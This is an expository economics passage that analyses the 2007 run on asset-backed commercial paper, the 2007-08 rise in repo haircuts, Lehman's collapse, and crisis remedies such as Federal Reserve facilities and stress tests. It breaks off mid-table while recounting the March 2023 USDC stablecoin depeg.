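An extra 47 basis points is a large change in the price of ABCP, but it pays lenders little for taking a risk. On $100 million lent overnight, it comes to about $1,300, which would compensate a lender for roughly a 1 in 7,700 chance of losing a tenth of the money that night. A lender who thought the danger was greater, or had no idea how great it was, was better off not lending. This fits Dang and colleagues' prediction that money markets adjust to a shock mainly through how much people lend.

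Many of the investors who stayed would lend only for shorter periods. The share of new paper due within ten days rose from 66 percent between January and July to 82 percent in August and September. As a result, programs had to sell paper more often to maintain the same level of borrowing. Each renewal gave lenders another chance to leave and more reason to wonder whether others would. Kacperczyk and Schnabl report that daily sales of new paper rose from $71 billion in early August to $106 billion in early September, even as the total outstanding fell.

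### Assets or promises?

The table uses Covitz and colleagues' figures for the paper outstanding at the end of each month, in billions of dollars.

| Type of program | Main assets | Promise of cash | July | August | December | Fall since July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-seller | Loans and unpaid bills from many firms | Full | 525 | 503 | 469 | 11% |
| Securities arbitrage | Highly rated securities | Full | 148 | 120 | 102 | 31% |
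| Single-seller, other than mortgages | Credit-card debts and car loans | Implied only | 126 | 79 | 51 | 60% |
| Collateralized debt obligations | Highly rated securities | Partial | 47 | 39 | 27 | 43% |
| SIV | Highly rated securities | Not full | 84 | 70 | 15 | 82% |
| Single-seller, mortgages | Mortgages and mortgage securities | Implied only | 23 | 4 | 2 | 91% |
| Hybrid and other | Mixed | Varied | 210 | 160 | 151 | 28% |

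The most useful comparison is between securities arbitrage programs, which banks set up to hold long-term securities off their own balance sheets, and SIVs. There were 35 programs of each type, and both types held highly rated securities, often without disclosing which. Securities arbitrage programs had about 27 percent of their assets in private mortgage securities, and SIVs had about a quarter. But banks had promised to supply all the cash the securities arbitrage programs might need, while SIVs planned to raise cash by selling assets. By December the securities arbitrage programs had lost 31 percent of their funding and the SIVs had lost 82 percent.

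Single-seller programs, which were backed by credit-card debts and car loans, shrank by 60 percent even though they had little to do with subprime mortgages. Most had only the option to extend their paper and no explicit promise of cash. Multi-seller programs also held assets plainly different from mortgages, but they had full support and shrank by 11 percent.

Weak support therefore seems to have hurt a program more than exposure to mortgages did. Mortgages still mattered, though. Securities arbitrage programs lost about three times as large a share of their funding as multi-seller programs with the same kind of support. The figures also overstate how much outside funding the well-supported programs kept. Kacperczyk and Schnabl note that guarantees often obliged banks to buy their own programs' paper, which still counted as outstanding after outside investors had left. Some credit-card lenders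 may also have chosen to borrow elsewhere.

Besides lacking that promise, SIVs operated under rules that could put a trustee in control if the prices of their assets fell quickly, and the trustee could then sell everything. Lenders to a SIV therefore had more reason to care about market prices than lenders to a securities arbitrage program, even when the two vehicles held similar bonds.

Investors seem to have treated very different programs alike in the first weeks and to have singled out the ones with weak support only later. In August, SIVs lost 17 percent of their funding and securities arbitrage programs lost 19 percent. SIVs paid an average overnight spread of 44 basis points that month, the same as multi-seller programs. By December, SIVs were paying 111 basis points and multi-seller programs 41. These averages cover only programs that could still sell paper.

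### Testing for indiscriminate flight

Covitz and colleagues tested this more formally with a probit model, which estimates how various features change the probability of an event. In simplified form, theirs is

Pr(program i is in a run in week t) = F(α + typeᵢ + sponsorᵢ + extendibleᵢ + ratingᵢₜ + τₜ)

The terms in brackets add up to a score, which F converts into a probability. The effects of a program's features can change from month to month. The last term, τₜ, is a weekly dummy, which takes the same value for every program in a given week.

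If investors were avoiding only SIVs and extendible paper, an ordinary program would be no more likely to be in a run in late August than at the start of the month. The model controls for those features, so its weekly terms would be close to zero. If investors were avoiding ABCP in general, the weekly terms would be large.

With a program's features held constant, its chance of being in a run was about 11 percentage points higher in the week of the BNP Paribas announcement than in the first week of August. Two weeks later it was about 25 points higher than in that first week, and through September it stayed between 15 and 25 points higher.

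From October on, most of the weekly terms are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Covitz and colleagues conclude that the indiscriminate part of the run had faded within weeks, which is probably too strong. The estimates for October to December still range from 12 to 21 points. They lose significance partly because they are smaller than in late September and partly because their margins of error are about twice as wide as in August. Some general reluctance to lend may have lasted all winter.

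The evidence that investors became more selective is firmer. In August, an SIV was about 27 percentage points more likely to be in a run than an otherwise similar program in the hybrid group, and by December the difference was 57 points. For extendible paper, the difference grew from 35 points to 49. Securities arbitrage programs were, if anything, less likely to be in a run than the hybrid group.

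Covitz and colleagues also found that in August and September, runs became more common when more of the whole market's paper was in default or extended. Defaults and extensions among programs of the same type had no clear additional effect in those months, but from October only they had a clear effect.

"Indiscriminate" here means only that the recorded features don't explain the runs. The model doesn't include what each program owned. If some investors knew what the programs owned and avoided particular programs of every type because of it, the weekly terms would also pick up part of that effect.

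To see what the weekly terms stood for, Covitz and colleagues replaced them with measures of stress in the wider market. In August and September, runs increased with the extra interest that banks charged each other for one-month loans, a sign of doubt about banks. They also increased as new paper across the market became shorter-term. But they didn't increase when subprime securities lost value. In those two months, runs were actually more common in weeks when the ABX index of these securities did better.

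This seems to favour Diamond and Dybvig's kind of run, in which lenders fear each other's withdrawals, over a run caused by fear about collateral. But two months give only nine weekly values of each measure, and anything that happened to rise over those weeks would appear to explain the runs.

### Did anyone investigate?

In Dang and colleagues' model, bad news makes it worthwhile for the lender to investigate unless the borrower asks for less. For many lenders in 2007, it was easier to buy something else. Kacperczyk and Schnabl find that commercial paper without specific assets behind it, which banks and companies issue directly, was barely affected in August. The amount outstanding stayed at about $980 billion over the following year.

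In the year before the crisis, overnight ABCP paid about 3 basis points more than the federal funds rate, while paper from financial firms paid about 1 basis point less. A fund that moved $100 million from ABCP to financial firms' paper gave up only around $40,000 a year. If the fund was going to leave unless it learned more, $40,000 a year was the most it could gain by finding out that its program was sound. (This is the bargain-hunting case of the formula for the value of information.) At August's average spread, the possible gain was more than ten times larger, which may have tempted some investors to take another look at the programs.

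Some funds also left because they feared bad publicity. Several money market funds told Moody's that they had cut their ABCP for this reason, since bad publicity might have led their own investors to withdraw. Investigating a program could not remove this concern. Even if a manager had studied the program thoroughly and found nothing wrong, the fund's shareholders would have seen only the words "asset-backed" in a list of holdings. The withdrawals these managers feared had not happened, and Covitz and colleagues note that flows into and out of money market funds were relatively stable for the rest of 2007.

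When investors became selective, they could rely on a program's type, its rating and whether its paper was extendible, without examining its mortgages. All of this had been public before August, and investors had already charged a few basis points more for extendible paper, though almost nothing extra for SIVs. Trade associations did recommend on September 12 that programs disclose their holdings, and Covitz and colleagues think better information may be one reason the general flight eased. They also suggest that investors may have realized many programs were safe, or that central banks may have calmed investors, but they can't tell which mattered most.

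The evidence is consistent with many holders first leaving without investigating and the rest then sorting programs by familiar, easy-to-check labels. The questions J.P. Morgan received show that some investors were trying to learn, but they were asking how ABCP worked in general, not what a particular program's assets would pay.

The cost of investigating is also fixed in the model. In August it probably rose, because when trading stopped even a large bank could no longer look up a price. In the model, a higher cost discourages the lender from investigating and so lets the borrower raise more. In August the higher cost seems to have frightened lenders away, perhaps because they took the missing price itself as bad news.

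Kacperczyk and Schnabl list three possible explanations for the market's decline: adverse selection, restrictions on money market funds, and borrowers switching to other sources of money. The switch can't explain much of the decline in August, since borrowers who no longer wanted the money wouldn't have paid sharply higher rates for it. Adverse selection is plausible, but it would have worked differently than in the dealers' market described earlier. Most investors buy commercial paper when it is issued and hold it until it matures, so they had little to fear from better-informed traders. Sponsors, however, knew more than lenders because they had chosen the assets. That had been true for years without frightening lenders, perhaps because most sponsors had promised to cover the losses.

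### The guarantee in place of the collateral

Acharya and colleagues argue that investors in most ABCP were relying on banks. They studied the programs that Moody's rated in the United States and Europe, which had about $1.2 trillion of paper outstanding in January 2007. About 61 percent carried a liquidity guarantee, under which the sponsor had to pay off maturing paper as long as the program's assets were not in default. Another 13 percent carried a credit guarantee, which applied even if the assets defaulted. The remaining paper, 19 percent extendible and 7 percent issued by SIVs, had weaker protection.

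Liquidity guarantees covered nearly every loss, even though they lapsed if the assets defaulted. The contracts usually defined default by a slow-moving measure, such as a downgrade below investment grade or a set rate of late payments. Half of all new paper matured overnight, so investors could almost always collect their money before the assets officially went into default.

Banks used liquidity guarantees to save capital. From 2004, American regulators required only a tenth as much capital against a liquidity guarantee as against the same assets on the bank's own books. Acharya and colleagues estimate that holding full capital would have cost a bank about 40 basis points a year on the assets, while programs earned about 10, so the programs were profitable only because of the rule. Banks with less equity relative to their assets also sponsored more paper with liquidity guarantees, but not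 more with credit guarantees, which saved no capital. In Spain and Portugal, where regulators required the same capital whether a bank guaranteed the assets or held them on its books, banks didn't sponsor programs.

If this is right, the collateral often mattered little, because a holder lost money only if the assets fell short and the bank also failed to pay. Suppose a fund put the chance of a shortfall at one in 20 and the chance of the bank failing at one in 1,000. If the two risks were independent, the chance of a loss was one in 20,000, and examining the assets would rarely have been worth the cost. Without a guarantee, the chance of a loss would have been one in 20. The same news about mortgages could therefore make SIV paper worth investigating but give investors little new reason to investigate a securities arbitrage program's paper.

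In the four months after August 9, the commercial paper outstanding at programs with extendible or SIV guarantees fell by about half relative to programs with liquidity guarantees. Programs with credit guarantees did about as well as those with liquidity guarantees, which suggests that investors saw the two as equivalent. Comparing programs with the same sponsor gives similar but less precise estimates. The type of asset also had some influence, as programs that held mainly unpaid bills kept more of their funding than others, even after allowing for the type of guarantee.

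In August, investors demanded an extra 44 basis points from multi-seller programs, while the paper that financial firms issued directly paid no extra. This is hard to explain if guarantees made the collateral irrelevant, because a claim backed by both assets and a bank's promise should be at least as safe as one backed by the promise alone. The comparison is loose, since some of the firms that issued paper directly didn't sponsor programs. Still, some investors seem to have been avoiding anything called asset-backed, whatever protection it had.

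Lenders also had reason to doubt the guarantees themselves. Citigroup backed $92.7 billion of ABCP with $90.9 billion of core capital, and the Dutch bank ABN Amro backed $68.6 billion with $31.2 billion. Sachsen Landesbank, a small German bank, had sponsored $12.5 billion with only $1.3 billion of capital. It couldn't honour its guarantees and needed a bailout on August 17. The two risks in the example are not independent if losses on a program's assets can ruin the bank. Covitz and colleagues think it implausible that private banks could have supported the whole market at once, so a careful lender could have worried about a sound program because of what its sponsor owed to other programs.

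### What investors lost

Holders of ABCP lost very little in the end. Acharya and colleagues traced the paper outstanding in July 2007 and found that programs representing 97.5 percent of it had met all their payments by the end of 2008. No program with a liquidity or credit guarantee defaulted. Among the others, 7.4 percent of extendible paper and 16.6 percent of SIV paper defaulted.

The losses on the programs' assets could not be observed, so these estimates assume loss rates of 5 and 15 percent. At those rates, sponsors would have lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, and outside investors between about $1.7 billion and $5.2 billion. Even the higher estimate for investors is less than 0.4 percent of their holdings.

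These results support the view that most holders didn't need to examine the mortgages, but they don't show that holders were wrong to leave. Some banks could keep their promises only because governments rescued them, and an investor in August 2007 couldn't be sure that would happen. Investors also lost very little by leaving, while the banks had to find the cash to replace their funding. Bank shareholders reacted quickly, and between August 8 and 10 the share price of a bank whose programs' paper equalled its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than that of a similar bank with no programs.

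The market never regained its old size. The Federal Reserve's *Commercial Paper Rates and Outstanding Summary* (2026) puts seasonally adjusted ABCP outstanding at $506.6 billion on November 18, 2026, a little over two-fifths of its 2007 peak even before adjusting for inflation. The market has been growing again, from $345.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $430.5 billion at the end of 2025.

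## The rise in repo haircuts, 2007 to 2008

When asset-backed commercial paper matures, its holder can buy more or leave. A repo lender can also keep lending, but lend less against the same bonds. Many did so in 2007 and 2008, and Gorton and Metrick regard this rise in haircuts as a bank run. Other economists argue that the run took place in only a small part of the market, or that it wasn't a run.

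### How a higher haircut works like a withdrawal

If a lender raises the haircut on a dealer's $100 million of bonds from zero to 10 percent, the dealer has to pay back $10 million, as if a depositor had withdrawn that much.

Gorton and Metrick (2012), in *Securitized banking and the run on repo*, illustrate the effect of haircuts with a repo market of $10 trillion. With haircuts of zero, borrowers can finance $10 trillion of bonds. If the average haircut rises to 20 percent, they are $2 trillion short. Early in the crisis, banks raised some of the shortfall by issuing new securities, but not nearly enough, so they had to sell bonds. The sales pushed down prices, which reduced the value of the remaining collateral and gave lenders a reason to ask for even larger haircuts.

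Haircuts also limit how many bonds a dealer can hold. Copeland, Martin and Walker (2011), in *Repo Runs*, describe a dealer with $1 billion of capital that buys bonds and repeatedly borrows against them to buy more. With a haircut of 5 percent, it can hold at most $1 billion ÷ 0.05 = $20 billion of bonds. If the haircut rises to 20 percent, the limit falls to $5 billion. A dealer at the old limit would have to sell three-quarters of its bonds, even if none of them had lost value.

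The $2 trillion is an illustration, since nobody knows the average haircut on all repo. It may also count the same shortage several times. *Sizing Up Repo* (Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov, 2012) gives the example of a money market fund that lends $1 to a dealer, which lends it to a second dealer, which lends it to a hedge fund. The same Treasury bond backs all three loans. Adding them up gives $3 of repo, although the fund lent only $1. If every lender raises its haircut to 20 percent, each dealer has to repay 20 cents but can also collect 20 cents, so only the hedge fund ends up short. Gorton and Metrick still prefer the larger total, because in a run a dealer may have to repay its lender before it can collect from the hedge fund.

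### Why lenders don't just charge more interest

Repo lenders already value bonds at market prices, which fall when the bonds become riskier, and they can charge a higher interest rate for any further uncertainty. In *Haircuts*, Gorton and Metrick argue that a higher rate doesn't protect a lender who has to sell the bonds after the borrower fails, because the buyer may know more about them and pay less than they are worth. A larger haircut gives the lender a safer claim on the same bonds, which can make the loan information-insensitive again.

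Suppose that after some bad news, bonds with a market price of $100 million could be worth anything from $80 million to $120 million, with all values equally likely. The dealer that owns them has a 1 percent chance of failing. If a lender advances the full $100 million, the bonds are worth less than the loan half the time, by an average of $10 million. Ignoring interest, learning their value before lending would be worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $10 million = $50,000. If the lender advances $90 million, the information is worth only $12,500, and at $80 million it is worth nothing. If an investigation costs $20,000, a haircut of 7.5 percent is just enough to make investigating pointless.

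As in Dang and colleagues' model, offering the lender a higher interest rate wouldn't have this effect, because the dealer pays the extra interest only if it survives.

In this example, the information is worthless if the dealer is certain to repay or if everyone knows what the bonds will sell for. Gorton and Metrick similarly suspect that a run on repo requires doubts about both the borrower and the collateral.

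Haircuts also have a simpler explanation. A lender that can't accept any loss needs a cushion large enough to cover a fall in the bonds' price before it can sell them, even if nobody is better informed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use this idea in their model. Both explanations predict larger haircuts on bonds whose prices are less predictable, so a rise in haircuts doesn't prove that lenders feared better-informed traders.

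### One dealer's haircuts

Gorton and Metrick obtained data from a large, unnamed dealer bank on the haircuts in its repo with other high-quality dealers. They divided the collateral into nine classes and took a simple average of the nine haircuts as their index. When lenders refused a class altogether, Gorton and Metrick counted its haircut as 100 percent. The index rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50 percent in late 2008.

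The table shows average haircuts in percent. All were zero in the first half of 2007, and the figures for 2008 include January 2009.

| Collateral | Second half of 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade corporate bonds (two classes, each with these averages) | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Securities made from car loans, credit-card debts and student loans | 0.9 | 9.5 |
| Residential and commercial mortgage securities, rated AA to AAA | 1.8 | 17.1 |
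| Residential and commercial mortgage securities, rated below AA | 3.7 | 18.6 |
| Securities made from loans to companies, rated AA to AAA | 1.8 | 18.7 |
| Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), rated AA to AAA | 8.3 | 53.5 |
| CDOs and company-loan securities without public prices | 10.5 | 57.3 |
| All subprime securities, and other loan-backed securities without public prices | 7.7 | 68.0 |
| Index | 3.9 | 27.2 |

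CDOs are securities made by pooling other debt, often including pieces of subprime securities. Lenders eventually refused all three classes in the last rows before the index, which amounts to a haircut of 100 percent. With three of the nine classes at 100 percent, the index would be 33 percent even if the other six had haircuts of zero. Those six averaged about 11 percent in 2008.

Gorton and Metrick used a simple average because nobody knew how much of each kind of collateral backed repo. The index might therefore overstate haircuts by giving too much weight to the classes that lenders refused. Leaving out Treasury securities could also make it too high. But it may understate the haircuts that hedge funds faced, which were larger than this dealer's, even for the same bond on the same day.

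Haircuts rose in a long series of steps. Gorton and Metrick date the first run on repo to August 2007, but haircuts averaged only 3.9 percent in the second half of that year, which suggests that lenders withdrew only a modest amount of funding by raising them. Haircuts rose much more in 2008.

### Doubts about banks

Gorton and Metrick also studied 392 series of spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for taking risk. Most were for securities made from loans. They wanted to know whether spreads moved with the ABX, the index of subprime mortgage securities, or with doubts about banks. They measured those doubts by the gap between the interest rate banks charged each other for three-month loans and the overnight rate they expected over the same period. The gap was about 8 basis points in early 2007.

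The two measures moved at different times. The ABX spread rose from 669 basis points at the end of June 2007 to 1,738 at the end of July, while the gap between bank rates barely changed. The gap rose from 13 basis points on July 26 to 40 on August 9, the day of the BNP Paribas announcement, and to 96 on September 10. It passed 100 when the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, and peaked at 364 on October 10.

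Spreads on securities with no direct connection to subprime mortgages tended to follow the gap between bank rates. The relationship was positive and statistically significant for 117 of 176 American series and 45 of 59 foreign series. Changes in the ABX predicted spreads no better than noise.

This doesn't rule out subprime mortgages as the original cause. Banks owned many of the securities, so doubts about banks could have come from subprime losses. The ABX also did not predict spreads across the full set of securities, which included subprime ones, so its weekly changes may have been a poor measure of investors' fears.

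Repo rates also rose with doubts about banks, but haircuts followed neither measure. In three of the five classes with enough data, haircuts were related to the expected volatility of spreads on the collateral. Gorton and Metrick could not observe those expectations directly, so they used how much spreads actually moved over the next four weeks. This result would fit if lenders wanted to avoid having to investigate, but it would fit equally well if they simply wanted a larger safety margin.

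### The E. coli comparison

Gorton and Metrick use a comparison with E. coli to explain why losses on mortgages would make lenders doubt a security made from car loans. When the American food regulator announces that bagged spinach is contaminated, sales of bagged lettuce fall too. Lenders knew that subprime losses existed but not where they were, and the car-loan security resembled the bad ones because it was also made by pooling loans.

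Haircuts on securities made from car loans, credit-card debts and student loans averaged 9.5 percent in 2008, against 0.9 percent on corporate bonds. This is the best evidence for the comparison. A recession threatens both kinds of debt, so worry about the economy can't easily explain such a large difference. Mortgage securities provide weaker evidence, even those that contained no subprime loans, because a fall in property prices hurts ordinary mortgages too.

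Lenders still distinguished between kinds of collateral. Haircuts on the classes without subprime mortgages peaked at 20 percent on average, while lenders refused the subprime-related classes altogether.

The comparison also understates the danger, because nobody could recall the mortgages the way shops can recall contaminated spinach. And avoiding safe spinach doesn't contaminate it, whereas a dealer with sound bonds can fail if nobody will lend against them.

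### How much funding was there to lose?

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried to measure how much cash dealers borrowed from outside the network of dealers and hedge funds. They collected data on about 16,000 repos from the filings of the 20 largest families of money market funds. They added survey data on securities lenders, which lend out shares and bonds and invest the cash they receive as collateral. The two groups provided about two-thirds of outside repo funding.

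In mid-2007 they had lent $930 billion through repo, but only $151 billion of it was against private securitized debt, which no government housing agency backed. That was 3 percent of the $5.2 trillion of that debt outstanding. Even if the missing third of lenders had accepted this collateral just as often, repo would have financed only a little over 4 percent of the debt.

The table compares this funding with other short-term funding for private securitized debt, in billions of dollars.

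| Source of funding | Mid-2007 | Early 2009 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCP | 1,173 | 511 | 662 |
| Securities that money funds and securities lenders held directly | 745 | 175 | 570 |
| Repo from money funds and securities lenders | 151 | 2 | 149 |

Repo accounted for only about a tenth of the total decline. The comparison is approximate because about half of the assets behind ABCP were loans not yet turned into securities, and the direct holdings included some ABCP. Repo against private securitized debt kept growing until Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, months after the run on ABCP began.

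Still, almost all of the $151 billion disappeared. Dealers still owned some of these securities and presumably needed to finance them, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues think lenders were unwilling to lend. The decline was concentrated among the dealers that had relied most on private collateral, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup. A withdrawal that was small relative to the whole market could therefore have seriously hurt a few important firms.

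### A run or a credit crunch?

Most money funds and securities lenders use tri-party repo, in which a clearing bank stands between borrower and lender, holds the collateral and checks its value. In bilateral repo, the two sides settle the loan themselves. Copeland and colleagues used confidential daily data on tri-party repo from July 2008 to January 2010. Haircuts on Treasury securities stayed the same, and those on private collateral rose from about 5 to 7 percent. (They calculate haircuts as a percentage of the loan, which gives slightly higher numbers.)

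In the same period, dealers lending bilaterally to clients such as hedge funds asked for much larger haircuts than lenders in tri-party repo did. The gap was over 10 percentage points for corporate bonds in 2009, and it peaked at more than 40 points for subprime securities. Copeland and colleagues conclude that there was no system-wide run on repo. But their data begin after Bear Stearns collapsed, when dealers could already borrow from the Federal Reserve in an emergency, which may have reassured lenders.

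Krishnamurthy and colleagues interpret the high bilateral haircuts as a sign of a credit crunch, in which dealers were short of money and lent less to others. In their model, when dealers have lent as much as they can, the bilateral haircut is

h = H / (H + D + M)

where H is the hedge funds' own money, D is the dealers' capital and M is what money funds lend to dealers. If H and D are each $5 billion and M is $90 billion, the haircut is 5 percent. If money funds cut their lending to $40 billion, it rises to 10 percent, even if they don't ask dealers for larger haircuts.

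Bilateral haircuts can thus rise without bilateral lenders becoming more worried about the collateral. But in the model they rise because the money funds have withdrawn, so it doesn't rule out a run by those funds. A loss of dealers' capital would also raise haircuts, without any run.

ICMA, a trade body for international capital markets, objects that Gorton and Metrick's data cover only complex securities made from loans, and no government debt. The 2012 index also includes two classes of corporate bonds, but haircuts on those barely rose. ICMA also estimates that higher haircuts reduced the value of collateral in the European repo market by less than 3 percent between June 2007 and June 2009, while the market shrank by 28.1 percent. Lenders there seem to have cut back mainly in other ways, such as reducing credit lines. About 80 percent of European collateral was government debt, so we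 can't infer from the estimate what happened in America.

### Collateral that went to the Federal Reserve

Gorton, Laarits and Metrick (2018), in *The Run on Repo and the Fed's Response*, reply that data on tri-party repo can't show what happened in bilateral repo, which had different lenders. The relative sizes of the two markets are also uncertain. ICMA suggests that tri-party repo may have been almost two-thirds of the American market, Copeland and colleagues put it at about 40 percent, and Gorton and colleagues cite a 2004 survey that implies a quarter.

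Nobody had full records of bilateral lending, so Gorton and colleagues looked at the collateral that banks brought to three of the Federal Reserve's emergency lending programs. The Federal Reserve's own haircuts were small and hardly changed. If private lenders suddenly demanded a larger haircut on a type of bond, banks that owned it had a reason to take it to the Federal Reserve instead.

After Lehman failed, banks borrowed more from the Federal Reserve's lending programs against the kinds of collateral whose bilateral haircuts had risen. At the program with the clearest result, a rise of 10 percentage points in the haircut on one kind of collateral was associated with extra borrowing against it that week equal to 0.227 percent of a bank's total assets, which would be about $2.5 billion for Goldman Sachs. The estimates control for changes in the bank's market value and in investors' view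 of its default risk.

This is good evidence that higher haircuts forced banks to find money elsewhere. But there was no clear effect before Lehman failed, even though haircuts had been rising for a year. The result at one of the three programs was not statistically significant, and the program with the clearest result had started to accept more kinds of collateral the day before Lehman's bankruptcy, which could explain part of the change. Banks would have gone to the Federal Reserve whether haircuts rose because of a run or because other dealers were short of capital.

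### How wide was the run?

By a rough calculation, higher haircuts could have removed hundreds of billions of dollars of repo funding. Copeland and colleagues estimate that dealers had about $6.1 trillion of repo borrowing outstanding on a typical day in July and August 2008. Government-backed securities made up about 83 percent of the collateral in tri-party repo. If the same was true of bilateral repo, private collateral backed about $1 trillion of the borrowing. Gorton and Metrick's haircut index averaged 27 percent in 2008. A haircut of that size on all the private collateral would have left borrowers about $280 billion short, and a 50 percent haircut would have left them about $520 billion short.

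Both figures are far below $2 trillion, but they are comparable to what ABCP programs lost in late 2007 and large enough to threaten dealers with little capital. The actual shortage could have been larger if bilateral lenders accepted riskier collateral than tri-party lenders did, or smaller if much of the borrowing was the same cash being lent from one firm to the next. The evidence of a run through haircuts is limited to private collateral, mostly in bilateral repo, and is strongest for securities linked to subprime mortgages.

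### Lehman's last week

Tri-party repo stayed calm except at Lehman, whose lenders left within days. On Monday, September 8, 2008, Lehman had 69 tri-party lenders. It had 50 on Wednesday, 41 on Friday, and 16 when it filed for bankruptcy the following Monday. The value of the collateral it pledged fell by 26 percent between Thursday and Friday alone.

Lehman's haircuts gave almost no warning. According to Copeland and colleagues, on Friday they were only about one percentage point higher than those of other large dealers, mostly because Lehman was pledging riskier collateral. Lenders also lent Lehman less against government-backed securities, which suggests they were more worried about Lehman than about the bonds. A run explains only part of the decline in Lehman's borrowing, because Lehman had planned some of it and was losing clients whose securities it had used as collateral.

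Dealers are used to selling bonds, so a larger haircut may be enough to keep them lending. Money funds have less reason to keep lending. Regulations prevent them from owning some of the securities they accept as collateral, and a larger haircut doesn't protect them from the kind of bad publicity that some funds had feared over ABCP. Changing a haircut in tri-party repo also meant amending a legal document, which could take a day or two, while a lender with an overnight loan could take its cash back the next morning.

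## How holders stopped asking questions again

Runs like the one on Lehman can stop for two reasons. Lenders may learn enough to trust the debt again, or someone may promise to cover the losses, so that what lenders don't know no longer matters. Banks and governments have tried both, often at the same time, and economists still disagree about how much lenders should know.

### Joint certificates and hidden accounts

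The United States went through five major banking panics between 1863 and 1914 without a central bank to deal with them. Banks in large cities belonged to clearinghouses, associations that settled cheques between member banks and did some of a central bank's work during panics.

In Holmstrom's account, a member bank could hand over loans it couldn't sell and receive loan certificates, for which all the members were jointly responsible. Banks used the certificates to pay each other, which left more cash for depositors. The clearinghouse kept secret which banks had borrowed. It also stopped members from publishing their accounts in the newspapers, although it required this in normal times, as Dang and colleagues point out. In the worst panics, banks also stopped paying out deposits in cash.

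Suppose ten banks each owe depositors $100 million and own loans worth $105 million, until one of them loses $20 million. Nobody outside knows which one, so depositors at all ten have reason to worry. But together the banks still own $1,030 million and owe only $1,000 million. If they stand behind each other's debts, no depositor needs to find the bad bank. If three banks had each lost $20 million, the group would have owned only $990 million, and the joint promise would have fallen short. (The real certificates protected depositors less than this, since members were jointly responsible only for the new debt.)

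A panic was over when the clearinghouse's certificates traded at face value again, and the member banks then resumed publishing their accounts. Holmstrom asks why the banks didn't stay joined, since the group looked stronger than its members. One possible answer is that separate banks had somebody to rescue them, while nobody could have rescued the clearinghouse. The first separate bank to fail also gave the others an early warning.

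The secrecy always came with a joint promise, so it is hard to tell how much the secrecy itself helped. A partial test came in 1933, when President Roosevelt temporarily closed all American banks. New York's regulators then stopped publishing the balance sheets of state-chartered banks, while federal regulators kept publishing those of national banks. Dang and colleagues cite Anderson and Copeland's finding that the state banks gained deposits, so secrecy evidently didn't frighten depositors away. But the government was also deciding which banks were sound enough to reopen, and that may have reassured people more than the missing balance sheets did.

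### The Federal Reserve as pawnbroker

In 2007 and 2008 the Federal Reserve lent against collateral that private lenders had begun to doubt. The table shows the three programs that Gorton and colleagues studied.

| Program | Opened | Borrowers | What they received | Amount lent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term Auction Facility | December 2007 | Banks that take deposits | Cash for 28 to 84 days | Nearly $500 billion in spring 2009 |
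| Term Securities Lending Facility | March 2008 | Large securities dealers | Treasury bonds for 28 days | Nearly $250 billion in September 2008 |
| Primary Dealer Credit Facility | March 2008 | Large securities dealers | Cash overnight | Over $150 billion in September 2008 |

In the first program, banks bid for a limited amount of cash, and they took all of it at every auction until Lehman failed. The Federal Reserve then raised the limit, and at every later auction banks bid for less than the amount offered. The second program let a dealer swap mortgage securities for Treasury bonds, which private lenders still accepted without a haircut.

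A bank that borrows from the central bank in an emergency may look weak, which can set off the run it is trying to avoid. The Federal Reserve therefore kept borrowers' names secret. By March 2008 it had also cut the extra interest it charged on ordinary emergency loans from 1 percentage point to a quarter of a point. In September 2008 a rule banned investors from betting against the shares of 797 financial firms. Dang and colleagues think this rule was also meant to hide which firms were weak, since falling share prices could have exposed them.

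Money market funds needed a different remedy because their own investors were leaving. On September 16, 2008, the day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy, a large fund that held Lehman's debt announced that its shares were worth 97 cents instead of $1. Investors rushed to withdraw their money from similar funds. Three days later the US Treasury offered to guarantee the value of existing investments in money market funds, and the withdrawals soon slowed.

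The loans and the guarantee worked, as far as they did, because the government could bear losses that a private lender couldn't. They gave investors no new information about mortgages.

### The stress tests of 2009

In early 2009 investors still doubted that the largest banks could survive the losses to come. American regulators estimated how the 19 largest banking companies would do in a deeper recession, and on May 7 they published each company's results. They projected losses of about $600 billion over two years and told ten of the companies to add a total of $74.6 billion in capital. Bank of America needed $33.9 billion of that. The government had promised to supply any capital that a company couldn't raise from private investors.

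Regulators named the weak banks in the middle of a crisis, and confidence improved. This counts against the view that secrecy is what calms lenders.

Holmstrom thinks the new capital ended the doubt, and that the public had to see enough of the process to believe there was enough capital. In late 2008 the government had planned to buy the banks' bad assets instead. He thinks that would have failed because people would have kept wondering about the remaining assets. Extra capital protects lenders whichever assets go bad, as long as the losses aren't too large.

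This kind of disclosure is consistent with the theory. The pawnbroker wanted a safe lower bound on the watch's value, and a stress test gives lenders something similar for a bank. It estimates how much the bank could lose in a bad year and whether its capital would cover the loss. A lender who believes the estimate has little reason to study the bank's loans.

Holmstrom contrasts this with the European stress tests of 2011, which left out the possibility that Greece would default and so found that banks needed implausibly little capital. Regulators then released detailed balance sheets so that investors could judge for themselves. According to Holmstrom, the disclosure did nothing to calm markets and may have made investors demand even higher interest from some European governments.

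Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, calmed holders by promising to do "whatever it takes". He gave no amount and no plan. Holmstrom considers that an advantage, because experts would have put any number into a spreadsheet and argued about it. But the promise also depended on the belief that Germany backed it.

These explanations are plausible, but Holmstrom offers them after the fact. He attributes the apparent success or failure of disclosure to whether there was enough capital, and nobody tried adding the same capital in secret. Investors also had good reason to distrust the European tests, so the tests' failure is weak evidence of what credible disclosure would have done.

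### A weekend below a dollar

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. USD Coin (USDC), issued by Circle, is the second largest. In March 2023 Circle held a little over $40 billion in reserves to back it. A few institutions could redeem USDC with Circle for dollars, but most holders could only sell it to another trader.

Circle kept some of the reserves at Silicon Valley Bank, which announced a $1.8 billion loss on March 8, according to *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026). Depositors soon withdrew over $40 billion in a single day. *In the Shadow of Bank Runs* (Du, Sonawane and Watsky, 2025) traces what happened next almost hour by hour.

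| Eastern time | Event | Effect on USDC |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, March 10, 11:37 a.m. | Regulators take over Silicon Valley Bank | Redemptions rise sharply |
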